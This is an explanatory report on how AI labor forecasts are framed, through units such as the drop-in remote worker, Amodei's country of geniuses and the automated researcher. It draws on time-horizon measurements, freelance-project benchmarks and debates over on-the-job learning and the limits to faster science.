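# Remote workers, geniuses, organizations and automated researchers: the units in which forecasts count AI labor

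## What a unit of AI labor measures

AI labor is work AI systems do that would otherwise take paid human time. Forecasters disagree about how much of it there will be in a few years, and also about what to count. An AI model doesn't have a headcount like a firm's, because its owner can run one copy or a million, at various speeds, on easy jobs or hard ones. So forecasters choose an imagined worker, or an imagined group of workers, as their unit of AI labor.

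Four such units turn up again and again:

- In June 2024 Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, wrote in *From GPT-4 to AGI* of a drop-in remote worker, an AI that a company can onboard like a human hire who works only through a computer.
- In July 2024 Bloomberg reported that OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, had defined five levels of progress, and the last of them, in the list given in Axios' *OpenAI nears "reasoning"-capable AI* (2024), is AI that can do the work of an organization.
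- In October 2024 Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, wrote in *Machines of Loving Grace* of a "country of geniuses in a datacenter", meaning millions of fast copies of a model that outdoes Nobel Prize winners in most fields.
- In October 2025 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, set two dates, as reported in MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *OpenAI Sets 2026 Goal for AI Research Intern, Plans $1.4T Compute Push* (2025): an automated "research intern" by September 2026 and a "true automated AI researcher" by March 2028.

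Aschenbrenner needed his unit for a forecast. He extrapolated trends in computing power and software, and argued that models could plausibly do an AI researcher's job by 2027. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, made a similar forecast in 2026. His *Automating AI Research* gives odds of 60% or more that by the end of 2028 an AI system could build its own successor with no people involved.

The automated researcher is a company goal for OpenAI. Altman offered it when asked when artificial general intelligence (AGI, loosely an AI that matches people at most intellectual work) would arrive. He called the term AGI "hugely overloaded" in remarks quoted in TechRadar's *OpenAI roadmap revealed*. In September 2026, OpenAI announced in *Research acceleration* that it had reached the intern goal by its own measurements.

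Amodei has since used his phrase in a policy argument, repeating the definition in January 2026 in *The Adolescence of Technology*. Fortune (2026) quoted his warning that such a country may pose "the single most serious national security threat" in a century. According to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026), he wrote the essay to jar governments, technology companies and the public, who he thinks underestimate the danger. Companies also use the units to promote themselves. OpenAI planned to share its five levels with investors, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Scale Ranks Progress Toward 'Human-Level' Problem Solving* (2024), and Clark mentions a start-up, Recursive Superintelligence, that raised $500 million to automate AI research.

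### Agents, tokens and inference

A language model on its own reads and writes text. A developer turns it into an agent by adding a scaffold, a program that gives the model tools such as a web browser or a command line. The model writes an instruction, the scaffold carries it out and returns the result, and the model reads that result before writing the next instruction. The loop continues until the agent finishes the task or reaches a limit on time or text.

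An agent can start other agents. Clark points to coding products such as Claude Code, in which one agent can supervise several sub-agents. This already makes counting awkward, because a user who gives a task to a supervisor with five sub-agents deals with one worker, while whoever pays for the chips is paying to run six.

Models read and write in tokens, pieces of text roughly the length of a short word. Developers count tokens and charge for them, so they are the closest thing AI labor has to a physical quantity. Aschenbrenner treats each token a model writes while working as a word of inner monologue, and estimates that a person thinks at about 100 tokens a minute. This rate gives forecasters one way to convert tokens into an equivalent number of people.

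Training produces a model, and inference is running it. A developer pays for inference every time the model does anything, much as an employer pays wages. OpenAI's November follow-up, *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026), put the median daily use of agents by the company's researchers at $2,400 in October, at list prices. Training and inference can also share chips, and Amodei's figure of millions of copies assumes that a company can run the model on the machines that trained it.

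### Time horizon

The most common measure of what agents can do is the time horizon, defined in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. A model's time horizon is how long a skilled human takes to do the tasks that the model completes at a stated success rate, usually 50%.

METR explains the procedure on its tracking page, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. It pays professionals, with about five years' experience on average, to attempt most of the tasks, and averages the times of those who succeed. Then it gives each task to an agent six times. The agent succeeds often on short tasks and seldom on long ones, and METR fits a curve to the results. In simplified form the curve is

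p(t) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

where p is the chance of success, t is the time the task takes a human, and β sets how steeply success falls off as tasks get longer. When t equals h the chance is one half, so h is the 50% time horizon. The 80% horizon comes from the same curve and is always shorter.

Clark puts Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February 2026, at about 12 hours. Later models have been harder to measure. When METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview in May, it warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its set of tasks. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), which METR published in November, adds much longer and more open-ended tasks, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), a summary of reporting by MIT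 Technology Review. One of the new tasks is to design an evaluation of AI systems, and METR's staff found none of the models' designs useful.

The 12 hours measure a task's difficulty by how long a person would need to do it. The agent's own running time is different, and agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. METR likens its human timings to those of a new hire or a freelancer with little context, and an employee who knows the project would often need less time. The tasks come mostly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and a computer can grade the answers.

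The 50% success rate is an average across tasks, so an agent can be reliable at some tasks and useless at others of the same length. METR reports that GPT-5 has a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and three hours, it always succeeded on about a third, always failed on about a third, and had mixed results on the rest.

The 2025 paper found that the horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019, and Newsroom America gives a doubling time of four months for the plot before the November update. But equal doublings are not necessarily equal steps in ability. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, refitted the data for 228 tasks and 26 AI systems without assuming that difficulty rises evenly with the logarithm of human time, and found that difficulty hardly rose between 2 and 30 minutes. Going from 3 minutes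 to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though each is a tenfold gain.

Results from ordinary work are lower. OpenAI estimates that in October 2026 its agents completed 46% of two-to-four-hour research tasks on their own, and 35% of tasks of four to eight hours. Success also varied by type of task. Agents succeeded unaided at 79% of jobs that involved monitoring training runs, but only 25% of those that involved writing code for inference and serving systems. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the technology writer Ramez Naam uses company data of this sort to argue that benchmark horizons badly overstate the length of real tasks that agents can handle. OpenAI's and METR's figures are not strictly comparable, because OpenAI estimates task lengths while METR mostly times people, and because OpenAI researchers' requests are messier than METR's tasks.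 Still, the results suggest that 12 hours is a generous estimate of how long an agent can work alone in an office.

### Five questions about the worker

Time horizon covers only part of what a forecast needs. Whoever counts AI labor, in any of the four units, has to settle five things:

- How skilled is one worker?
- How many copies run at once?
- How fast does each one work?
- How long does it work without help?
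- What work does it do?

The original descriptions settle some of these and leave others open.

| Unit | Skill | Copies | Speed | Time without help | Work |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drop-in remote worker | A capable human hire | Open | Open | Weeks | Any job a person can do remotely |
| Country of geniuses | Above a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields | Millions | Roughly 10 to 100 times human | Hours, days or weeks | Anything a person can do through a computer |
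| AI organization | Enough for an organization's work | Open | Open | Open | Whatever the organization does |
| Automated researcher | An AI researcher; for the intern, well-defined tasks only | Open | Open | Open; for the intern, some tasks worth a few days, under human direction | AI research |

A forecaster must assume a number of copies and a speed, if the unit doesn't specify them, to estimate how remote workers will affect wages or how automated researchers will affect the pace of AI research. Aschenbrenner does so within the same chapter, when he moves from one agent that joins a company to "millions of automated researchers". Two forecasters who make different assumptions can therefore use the same unit to mean very different amounts of labor.

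### Example: one fleet, two descriptions

Suppose a company has enough chips to run either 1,000 copies of a model at human speed or ten copies at 100 times human speed. Both options give it 1,000 worker-hours of running time per hour.

Like current models, the model solves hard technical problems well but handles the unwritten routines of an office poorly. An analyst who watches it do office work describes the fleet as 1,000 junior clerks, while another who watches it solve technical problems describes the fleet as ten experts working at high speed.

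The analyst who thinks of the fleet as clerks will ask how many clerical salaries it replaces and how quickly it clears a backlog. He will not expect discoveries, because a thousand clerks together cannot solve a problem that none of them can solve alone. The analyst who thinks of it as experts will notice that each one does a 40-hour week of thinking in 24 minutes. She will forecast discoveries and worry about how long the experts must wait for laboratory results.

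METR draws a related distinction between tasks. It counts a thousand separate one-hour mathematics problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times, because many people could share them out. Debugging a complex system is harder to divide, because each repair exposes the next fault and later steps depend on what the worker has already tried. So although both analysts have described the same chips and model, the clerks are suited to the mathematics problems, while debugging depends more on speed and skill than on the number of workers.

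### Three ways for AI labor to grow

Writers often say that AI labor will "compound", and the word blurs three processes.

The simplest way to get more AI labor is to run more copies on more chips. An October 2026 report listed on the *Economic impact of AI* page of Epoch AI, a research organization that tracks AI trends, estimates that the memory shipped through 2027 could run 33 to 171 million agents at once on frontier models, the most capable available. The number of agents grows this way as fast as companies buy hardware, even if no agent works on AI.

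Better software improves each copy of a model. Aschenbrenner estimated that better algorithms cut the computing power needed for a given result by about half an order of magnitude a year, which is roughly threefold, or about a hundredfold over four years. He added gains from "unhobbling", such as giving a model tools or letting it reason step by step. Epoch AI found that the price of a given level of performance has fallen about 13-fold a year since 2023, though cheaper hardware may explain some of that. Software savings can also let more copies run on the same chips, so a forecaster who applies the same saving to both the number of workers and their quality counts it twice.

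Finally, AI labor can compound in the strict sense, by helping to improve algorithms or design chips that produce more or better AI labor. A fleet of 1,000 workers that triples every year because its owner buys chips reaches 27,000 after three years. If the workers' own research raises the yearly multiple from three to four and then to five, the fleet reaches 60,000 instead, and the gap keeps widening for as long as the multiple rises.

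METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which draws on unusually close access to the company, provides some evidence of this process. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* (2026), the assessment found that the benchmark scores of Anthropic's models have risen since October 2025 at about 1.9 times the earlier rate, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR attributed most of the acceleration to AI and ruled out faster growth in training compute as the cause. Outsiders cannot check this attribution because the scores come from Anthropic's own version of a capability index and the company redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Human researchers also remained in control and used the models largely as assistants.

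With no people in the loop, the growth could be much faster. Aschenbrenner thinks that millions of automated researchers could fit a decade of algorithmic progress into a year or less. Phil Trammell of Epoch AI doubts that numbers alone would be enough. In a July 2026 report, he argued that progress may depend on how well the work of so many researchers can be divided, coordinated and combined.

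## The drop-in remote worker

The drop-in remote worker is the unit closest to an ordinary employee. In Aschenbrenner's full description, the agent joins a company, messages colleagues on Slack and uses the company's software. It submits pull requests, which are code changes that colleagues review before accepting. When given a big project, it does the equivalent of several weeks of independent human work.

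Aschenbrenner described the drop-in remote worker in *From GPT-4 to AGI*, a chapter of his essay series *Situational Awareness*. He expected AI systems to be able to do basically every remote job by 2027. In the same chapter he defined AGI more narrowly, as an AI that could fully do the work of an AI researcher or engineer. A model might meet the narrower definition and still do bookkeeping poorly, so a forecast about drop-in remote workers depends heavily on which remote jobs the forecaster has in mind.

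Aschenbrenner thought the remote worker would need only a somewhat better model than GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model at the time. He considered GPT-4 already intelligent enough for a decent part of many people's jobs, but it had no long-term memory, could barely use a computer, mostly answered without reasoning first and had no information about the company it was working for. If unhobbling did not remove these limitations, he wrote, the world might be stuck with "merely expert chatbots, rather than expert coworkers".

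Others in the field use the same standard. Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, said in October 2025 that an agent should be like an employee or intern you would hire to work with you. In remarks that the programmer Simon Willison quoted on his blog, Karpathy said that agents could not yet fill that role and that he expected getting them there to take about a decade.

### Three ingredients

According to Aschenbrenner, a chatbot has to gain three abilities to become a remote worker: getting to know a company, thinking for a long time and using a computer.

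A clever new employee is not much use five minutes after arriving but quite useful after a month, once she has read the company's documents, talked to her team and got to know the code. Aschenbrenner proposed giving a model the same background through a very long context, the text a model can take into account at once. Contexts had grown from 2,000 tokens for GPT-3 to more than a million for Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro. Given a dictionary and a grammar in its context, Gemini had learned a language that was not on the internet.

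The models of 2024 could make good use of only a few hundred tokens of reasoning, equivalent to a few minutes' thought at Aschenbrenner's rate of 100 tokens a minute. At that rate, a person working 40 hours a week uses 240,000 tokens, so an agent working alone for three weeks would have to produce about 720,000 tokens of coherent work. Models went off course or got stuck long before that. Aschenbrenner suspected that they had never learned to keep going because the internet has few records of how people think through month-long projects. He hoped that a modest amount of reinforcement learning, in which developers reward a model for successful attempts, would teach it to plan and correct its own errors.

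He expected large gains from letting language models think longer. A 2021 experiment with the board game Hex had shown that about 16 times more computing power during play could make up for ten times less during training. If language models behaved similarly, letting them think 10,000 times longer would improve them about as much as a roughly thousandfold increase in training compute. However, most projects at work lack the fixed rules and clear winner that Hex has.

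Developers have since begun training models to reason at length, and Claude Opus 4.6 has a 12-hour time horizon, far longer than GPT-4's. But an agent that misunderstands its instructions on the first morning can still spend the remaining 700,000 tokens on the wrong project.

Aschenbrenner thought computer use looked like the most straightforward of the three. The worker would join video calls, read shared documents, send emails and use the company's applications through the screen, as a person does. Two Anthropic researchers, Sholto Douglas and Trenton Bricken, were similarly confident in 2025. They expected that by the end of 2026 a user could ask an agent to do her taxes, and it would collect the receipts, email people for missing invoices, ask her about doubtful expenses and file the form.

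Patel (2025), who had interviewed them on his podcast, disagreed with this forecast. He argued that training is slow because an agent may have to work for two hours before anyone can tell whether it has done the job right. Developers also have no store of recorded computer use comparable to the text they took from the internet. He gave even odds that by 2028 an AI could handle a small business's taxes as well as a competent manager could in a week.

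In February 2026 Amodei still counted computer use among the things blocking deployment. In Patel's interview *Dario Amodei — "We are near the end of the exponential"*, he recalled that scores on OSWorld, a benchmark of tasks performed on a computer, had climbed from about 15% to between 65% and 70% in fifteen months. An agent that fails three tasks in ten is still hard to leave unsupervised with a company's accounts, and Amodei said computer use had to become more reliable.

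### The "sonic boom"

To use a weaker model, a company has to redesign workflows, connect databases and build checks around the model's mistakes, work that Aschenbrenner called "schlep". A drop-in worker would need much less of this, because it would fit into a role the company already has for a human. He thought drop-in workers might arrive before companies had finished the schlep, so the economic value of AI would jump. He called this a "sonic boom".

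Suppose a law firm needs two years to rebuild its procedures around a model that drafts contracts well but cannot navigate the firm's files. After one year, a drop-in worker comes on the market. The firm abandons the rebuild and gives the new agent an account and a list of cases. Its gains from AI go from almost nothing to a great deal within months, although the models improved steadily throughout.

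The jump depends on companies being slow to profit from the weaker models, and Anthropic's sales suggest that many were not. Amodei told Patel that revenue rose from nothing to $100 million in 2023, to $1 billion in 2024 and to between $9 billion and $10 billion in 2025. The growth was very fast but regular, and it came from models that were not drop-in workers. Revenue is an imperfect measure of value to customers, though, and much of this demand came from programmers, who adopt new tools more easily than most people.

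Patel drew a different conclusion from the same reasoning. An AI can read a company's entire chat history in minutes, he argued, and an employer who has tested one copy knows what all the others are like. Hiring people is much more trouble, yet employers pay more than $50 trillion a year in wages. He called talk of slow diffusion "cope" and suspected that if companies are slow to take on AI workers, it is because the AIs are not good enough.

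Amodei replied that even a good and simple product spreads at a limited speed. Claude Code is very easy for a developer to set up, but large enterprises adopt it many months later than start-ups. Their lawyers have to approve it, it has to pass security and compliance checks, and executives have to explain the purchase to the managers below them. Companies have long-established procedures for hiring people and few for hiring agents, so some schlep would remain however capable the worker. A series of smaller jumps, starting with start-ups, is therefore more likely than a single economy-wide boom.

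### The remote worker in *AI 2027*

In *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and colleagues, 2025), the remote worker reaches the public after the geniuses exist. A fictional company, OpenBrain, automates its own coding in March 2027 and has a "country of geniuses" by June. The public gets Agent-3-mini in July, in a chapter called "The Cheap Remote Worker". It is less capable than the model OpenBrain uses internally, but it is ten times cheaper and still better than a typical OpenBrain employee.

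Companies almost stop hiring programmers. In nearly every white-collar profession, several credible start-ups promise to replace the old way of working. Consultants who help businesses integrate AI do better than ever, which suggests that even this remote worker takes some effort to integrate.

In this scenario the remote worker is a by-product of research automation. OpenBrain spends months using better models to improve its own AI before it sells a general office worker, so people who looked for progress only in ordinary office jobs would notice it late. Kokotajlo and colleagues chose 2027 because they thought it was the single most likely year, though their median estimates were somewhat later. In July 2025 they moved their median for the underlying coding milestone another year and a half later.

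They also assume that models keep learning. From January 2027, OpenBrain updates its Agent-2 model every day, using data that the previous day's version produced. This would make the model better in general, but it would not necessarily teach a copy at an insurance company how a particular manager likes her reports. Employees learn a great deal of this kind of detail.

### Learning on the job

Patel believes this kind of learning is the main thing models lack. In his June 2025 essay, he wrote that he had spent more than a hundred hours building AI tools to clean up transcripts, pick out clips and help with his writing. He rated the models five out of ten at these tasks. He accepts that a model may start out better than the average person, but says his human editors have improved by noticing what he and the audience like, while the model has not improved since the first day.

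Patel compares users who keep rewriting a model's instructions to a teacher who gives each saxophone student only one attempt. When the student makes a mistake, the teacher sends them away, writes down what went wrong and hands the notes to the next student, who has also never played. No student learns the saxophone this way, however good the notes become.

Models learn a little within a session. Patel found that if he rewrote a model's bad paragraphs and explained why, its suggestions became useful after about four paragraphs, but the improvement was gone by the next session. Written summaries only partly solved this problem. Claude Code compresses long sessions into summaries, and Patel noticed that it would then undo an optimization that had taken a lot of work to find, because the summary left out the reason for it.

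He estimated that less than a quarter of white-collar employment would have disappeared if AI progress had stopped in 2025. He gave even odds that by 2032 an AI would learn any white-collar job as easily as a person does. He expected the value of AI to rise sharply once that happens, because copies of a model could pool their experience, and one model would in effect learn every job at once.

Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, disagreed about the cause in a comment on Patel's essay. He thinks people learn at work mostly by noticing when something has gone well or badly and adjusting, which is close to what reinforcement learning does. Models are worse than people at judging their own work and need many more examples, but both weaknesses are shrinking. He added that learning was often not the obstacle, because in mid-2025 models failed to match a programmer who had three hours for a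 task, which is too short for learning on the job to matter much.

One of the people behind *AI 2027* also replied, giving even odds of human-like learning by the end of 2028. He expects AI systems that code better than people to speed up research, which would then solve continual learning. On this view, the automated researcher arrives first and makes the fully capable remote worker possible.

In February 2026, Amodei answered that models may not need to learn as people do. He told Patel that users of coding agents seldom complain that the model hasn't worked at the company for a year. The model reads the code into its context, and so takes in at once what a new engineer might need six months to understand. A video-editing agent could similarly watch Patel's old interviews, study the history of edits, look at how viewers reacted and ask his staff questions.

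Patel objected that programmers have an unusual advantage because their code is a written record of the project, and few people in other jobs have such a record. He also mentioned a study in which experienced developers working on code they knew well felt faster with AI but, by his account, got about 20% less done.

They also disagreed about how much a context can hold. Amodei said a million tokens could be worth days or weeks of human learning. At Aschenbrenner's rate for human thinking, a million tokens is a little over four weeks of work, and six months of work is more than six million tokens. This overstates the requirement, because much of what an editor thinks in six months is not worth keeping, but the gap is still large. Patel noted that context lengths had hardly grown in two years and that models use very long contexts poorly. Amodei called this an engineering problem. Developers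 must train models on longer texts, and the chips must store intermediate results for every token in the context, which takes up a lot of memory. A remote worker with a long memory would therefore cost more to run, and fewer copies would fit on the same chips.

Amodei also said that Anthropic was working on continual learning and had a good chance of solving it within a year or two. He expects most of the economic value to arrive without it.

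Amodei's argument is convincing for jobs that leave good records. Patel's experience partly supports it, because the model improved once it had enough of his corrections. Where records are poor, Patel has the better case. An editor who senses that her employer has become bored with a certain kind of joke may never write that down, and then even a very long context would not contain it.

### What the employer has to supply

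The word "drop-in" also takes for granted some things that a better model cannot provide by itself.

Before an agent can work for a company, someone has to create accounts for it and decide which files it may read, which messages it may send and how much money it may spend. The Star's *Meet the new AI coworker who won't stop snitching to your boss* (2026) describes customers of Junior, a virtual employee that companies hire by subscription. At Bota, a ten-person start-up, Junior contributes to product development and uses earlier sales calls to contact users about custom updates. OPTI, a Japanese tax technology company, uses it to research tax, follow changes in regulation and prepare tasks for the rest of the staff. OPTI's chief executive says the company treats Junior like a new employee, defines what it can and cannot touch and supervises its work.

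Such caution limits how much labor an employer gets. An agent without permission to send email can draft a message, but a person still has to read and send it. Wider permissions carry more risk, especially because agents work quickly and one mistake can affect many files before anyone checks.

A worker also needs tacit knowledge, the unwritten understanding of how a company does things. The company has to turn some of it into instructions, and may not know what to write until the agent makes a mistake. Every, a media and consulting company, describes in *What I learned onboarding our AI project manager* how it "fired" several earlier versions of its agent Claudie because the company had not structured them properly. Every says the version it kept tracks client projects and saves the team 15 hours a week. That is less than half of a full-time job, and people had to do a good deal of work on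 Claudie's design first.

Colleagues may not treat an agent as one of them. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, wrote in a post that Willison (2026) reproduced that many employees there connect their ChatGPT to Slack, but that they really dislike it when a coworker's ChatGPT asks them for help, even with work they would happily do if the coworker asked. Aschenbrenner's drop-in worker routinely messages colleagues. If people ignore the messages, the worker will be slower than its intelligence suggests, because much office work is getting information from other people.

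Finally, someone has to answer for mistakes. An employee who files a false tax return can lose her job or face a regulator. If an agent files it, responsibility falls on the company and probably on whoever assigned the work. That person has reason to check the return before it is filed, and the time spent checking reduces the labor the agent saves.

### Results on freelance projects

The best public test of the remote worker is the *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025), which collects 240 projects that people had done for money or as a professional commission. Most came from freelancers on Upwork, an online marketplace. The projects include game development, product design, architecture, data analysis and audio and video production. The median project took a professional 11.5 hours and cost $200, but a few very large projects raised the averages to 28.9 hours and $633.

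Each agent gets the client's brief and the files that the freelancer worked from. Human evaluators compare its work with the freelancer's and decide whether a reasonable client would accept it. Work fails if it misses the brief, however polished it is, or if it falls below professional standards. The automation rate is the share of projects in which the agent's work is at least as good as the freelancer's. Evaluators agreed with each other more than 94% of the time.

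In October 2025 the best agent managed 2.5%. Scores have risen quickly since then, as the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports:

| System | Automation rate |
|---|---|
| Best agent at launch, October 2025 | 2.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, with the Claude Cowork scaffold | 4.17% |
| GPT-5.5 | 6.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8.3% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 15.8% |

Other accounts, including The Decoder's *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs* and Clark (2026) in *Import AI 464*, give Fable 5 a slightly higher score of 16.1%, which Clark dates to July 2026. The difference is less than one project. The three newest models had stronger scaffolds than earlier ones, which may explain part of the rise.

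The 12-hour time horizon of Opus 4.6 is close to the length of the median freelance project, yet the model completed only about one project in 24. The freelancers reported their own times, but differences in how time was measured could hardly explain so large a gap. METR's tasks are mostly technical, whereas a freelance client wants a finished, professional-looking animation or floor plan in the right file format. Forecasters who apply a software time horizon to all remote work will therefore overestimate how much of that work agents can do.

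The automation rate does not show how much money a client would save. Mazeika and colleagues propose a second measure for that, which they call autoflation:

autoflation = 1 − (cost using AI wherever it succeeds more cheaply) / (cost using people only)

Suppose a client has two projects, one costing $200 and the other $1,800. If an agent completes the first acceptably for $10 and fails at the second, its automation rate is 50%, but the client's bill falls only from $2,000 to $1,810, so autoflation is 9.5%. An agent could therefore raise its automation rate a lot by mastering small jobs and still replace little paid work.

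### Other work benchmarks

Agents perform much better on GDPval, a benchmark in which experts grade work products from a range of professions. Mazeika and colleagues describe models as near human parity on such tasks, which include writing, web search and administration. They chose longer and more varied projects for their own study. A model can write a report nearly as well as a professional and still be unable to complete most of the projects that freelancers sell.

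Scores also depend on whether an agent gets credit for unfinished work. Snorkel AI's *Agents' Last Exam v1.1* tests agents on 122 long professional tasks from 55 sub-industries. Gemini 4 Carbon has the highest pass rate, 45.9%, but scores 77.4% on the table's other measure, which appears to give partial credit. GPT-6 Astra passes 42.6% and scores 73.1%. Partial credit can show that agents are improving, but someone still has to finish the work. Results from computer-use tests, including OSWorld's successor, OSWorld 2.0, are therefore hard to interpret without knowing which kind of score the developer is reporting.

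### Why a good score is not a finished job

Brand and Burnham (2026), in *What do "economic value" benchmarks tell us?*, reviewed the Remote Labor Index, GDPval and a third benchmark, APEX-Agents, for Epoch AI. They expect progress on all three to correlate with real usefulness. But because the tasks are well defined and fairly self-contained, they conclude that even high scores would not mean that AI could do a digital profession from end to end.

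A benchmark has to leave out part of a remote worker's job. For the Remote Labor Index, Mazeika and colleagues excluded projects that require interaction with people, and work whose results take time to appear, such as search engine optimization. They also made sure that each brief contained enough information to complete the project. An employee, by contrast, often receives a vague request and has to find out what her manager wants, learn which colleague has the missing data and change the plan when the client changes his mind. The benchmark tests two of Aschenbrenner's three ingredients, long work and the use of software. It hardly tests the third, onboarding, because a freelancer on a one-off project does not join the company.

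A low automation rate may also understate what agents could do in a software company, because of how the work was selected. The benchmark excludes back-end software development, which evaluators could not easily judge on their platform, and contains a lot of design work, at which models are weaker.

Amodei explained to Patel how automating tasks differs from replacing workers in software engineering. A model might write 90% of the lines of code, then all of them, then do 90% of an engineer's tasks from start to finish, and then all of today's tasks. Each stage is a big step beyond the one before, and even at the last one engineers could move on to managing and to new work. Demand for engineers would fall by 90% only later. A forecaster who assumes that a company needs 90% fewer programmers because AI writes 90% of its code is skipping most of these stages.

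Checking adds another cost. Suppose a job takes a person T hours, an agent does it acceptably with probability p, and a supervisor needs r hours to check the result. If the agent has failed, the supervisor does the job herself. On average she spends

r + (1 − p)T

hours, which is less than T only if p is greater than r/T. For a ten-hour job that takes two hours to check, the agent must succeed more than 20% of the time before it saves her anything. Fable 5's 16% would fall short. The real threshold may be lower, because people can often repair a failed attempt, or higher, because the agent also costs money. The supervisor benefits most from work that takes long to do and little time to check.

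A fairer trial of the drop-in worker would put an agent in one job for several months, with real colleagues and unclear instructions, and compare its progress with a human hire's. The nearest attempts so far mostly have agents run small businesses. Wiblin (2026), a podcast host who reviewed them in July, describes simulated vending machine businesses, an "AI Village" whose agents organize live events, and a real café and shop where AI managers deal with staff, suppliers and government paperwork. He reports that models still struggle with complex real-world tasks, and he counts the gap between clean and messy work among the four biggest unresolved questions in forecasting AGI.

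## The country of geniuses in a datacenter

Amodei expects AI that can match a competent remote worker to arrive at the same time as AI that can match a genius. In February 2026, Patel asked him when an AI would be as good as a video editor who had spent six months learning the job. Amodei replied that the "country of geniuses" would be able to do that job, and guessed that the "country" was one to three years away.

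Amodei first used the phrase to sum up what he calls "powerful AI", a term he prefers to AGI. He wanted to describe the five to ten years after such a system arrives, and to give that period a definite starting point, he listed six properties the system would have. He largely set aside when it would arrive, saying only that it could be as early as 2026 or take much longer.

### The six properties

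The model is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields, including biology, programming, mathematics, engineering and writing. It can prove unsolved theorems and write extremely good novels. No human meets this standard, since a chemistry laureate is rarely also a great novelist. Scientists win Nobel Prizes for discoveries, so the comparison also implies more than high exam scores.

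**Interfaces.** Amodei describes a model that can do anything a person can do through a computer, such as join calls, use a mouse and keyboard, order materials and direct other people, and do it better than the most capable humans. The models of February 2026 fell well short because their computer use was unreliable.

The model can work alone on tasks that take hours, days or weeks, and it asks for clarification when it needs to. Aschenbrenner's remote worker can do almost the same.

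The model Amodei describes has no body, but it can operate robots and laboratory equipment through a computer, which few remote jobs involve. He includes this ability because he is especially interested in biology, where someone has to run the experiments.

The computers that trained the model can run millions of copies of it, which take in information and act at roughly 10 to 100 times human speed. This definition is broad enough to include both two million copies at ten times human speed, which would put in as many hours of work as 20 million people, and nine million copies at 100 times human speed, which would put in as many as 900 million people.

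The copies can work on unrelated tasks or collaborate as people would, perhaps with some trained for particular jobs. The definition doesn't specify how millions of copies would divide up a problem.

A single AI copy with ordinary skill, working at human speed, would be a drop-in remote worker. The country of geniuses adds genius, numbers, speed and cooperation, and a company could have any of these without the others. It might run a million copies that do competent clerical work, or a few that are brilliant at mathematics but can't manage a calendar. Amodei's definition requires all of these properties at once, so progress on one is weak evidence that the country is close. In 2026, AI systems solved open problems in mathematics, but the best agent failed most of the freelance projects in the Remote Labor Index.

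### Marginal returns to intelligence

Amodei rejects two extreme views of what the country could achieve. He does not expect superior intelligence to build on itself and transform the world within days, because building hardware and running experiments take time. He finds it equally implausible that data and social factors already limit progress so tightly that more intelligence would add very little, because he can think of hundreds of problems on which a large group of very smart people would make much faster progress.

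To find a position between the two, he borrows an idea from economics. The marginal return to an input is the extra output from one more unit of it when the other inputs stay the same. An air force that has run out of planes gains little by hiring more pilots. Amodei proposes asking the same question about intelligence: how much does being smarter help with a particular task, and how soon? He names five things that could limit the benefit:

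- **Speed of the outside world.** Cells and animals develop at a fixed pace, and many experiments cannot start until earlier ones have finished.
- **Data.** Particle physicists have plenty of ingenious theories, but too little accelerator data to choose between them.
- **Complexity.** Some systems are chaotic, such as three bodies moving under one another's gravity. Even a very powerful AI could predict them only slightly further ahead than today's computers can.
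- **Human constraints.** The geniuses would have to respect laws, the rules for clinical trials and people's reluctance to change their habits.
- **Physical law.** Nothing travels faster than light, and a computer must spend a minimum amount of energy on every bit it erases.

Physical laws are absolute, but intelligence may loosen the other limits over time. The geniuses might learn from cells in a dish what now requires experiments on live animals, or help build a bigger particle accelerator. Amodei therefore expects these other limits to matter most at first.

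### The tenfold speed-up in biology

Amodei, a former biologist, uses biology as his main example. He describes AI as a virtual biologist that designs experiments and has laboratory robots or people run them. In his view, about one major discovery a year drives more than half of progress in the field. Most of these discoveries are tools or techniques, such as genome sequencing and CRISPR gene editing. He guesses that powerful AI could make them at least ten times as often, and so fit 50 to 100 years of progress into 5 to 10. He calls this the "compressed 21st century".

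He gives several reasons to think that these discoveries depend on talent. A small number of researchers make them, often the same people repeatedly, which suggests skill. Many could have come sooner. For example, biologists had known about CRISPR in bacteria since the 1980s, but took another 25 years to realize that they could use it to edit genes in general. Successful projects often started small and with little money. Since most discoveries do not depend on one another, scientists could pursue many at the same time.

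Repeated success is weaker evidence than it looks, because a scientist who makes one great discovery gets better students and larger grants, which also make a second discovery more likely. The delay with CRISPR is better evidence, since the relevant facts were available the whole time.

Faster thinking alone would not produce a tenfold speed-up. Suppose a share w of a project's time goes on waiting for experiments, and AI does everything else s times faster. The project then speeds up by a factor of

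1 / (w + (1 − w)/s)

which can never exceed 1/w. If 40% of a ten-year project is waiting, a scientist who thinks 100 times faster still needs just over four years, so the project goes only about 2.5 times faster.

But Amodei's estimate concerns how many discoveries biologists make per decade, and they can make more by running more projects in parallel. This is why he is open to the idea of 1,000 years of progress in 5 to 10 years, which he admits may sound absurd, but very skeptical of 100 years of progress in one year. More projects would need more laboratory benches, animals and technicians, which he does not list as limits.

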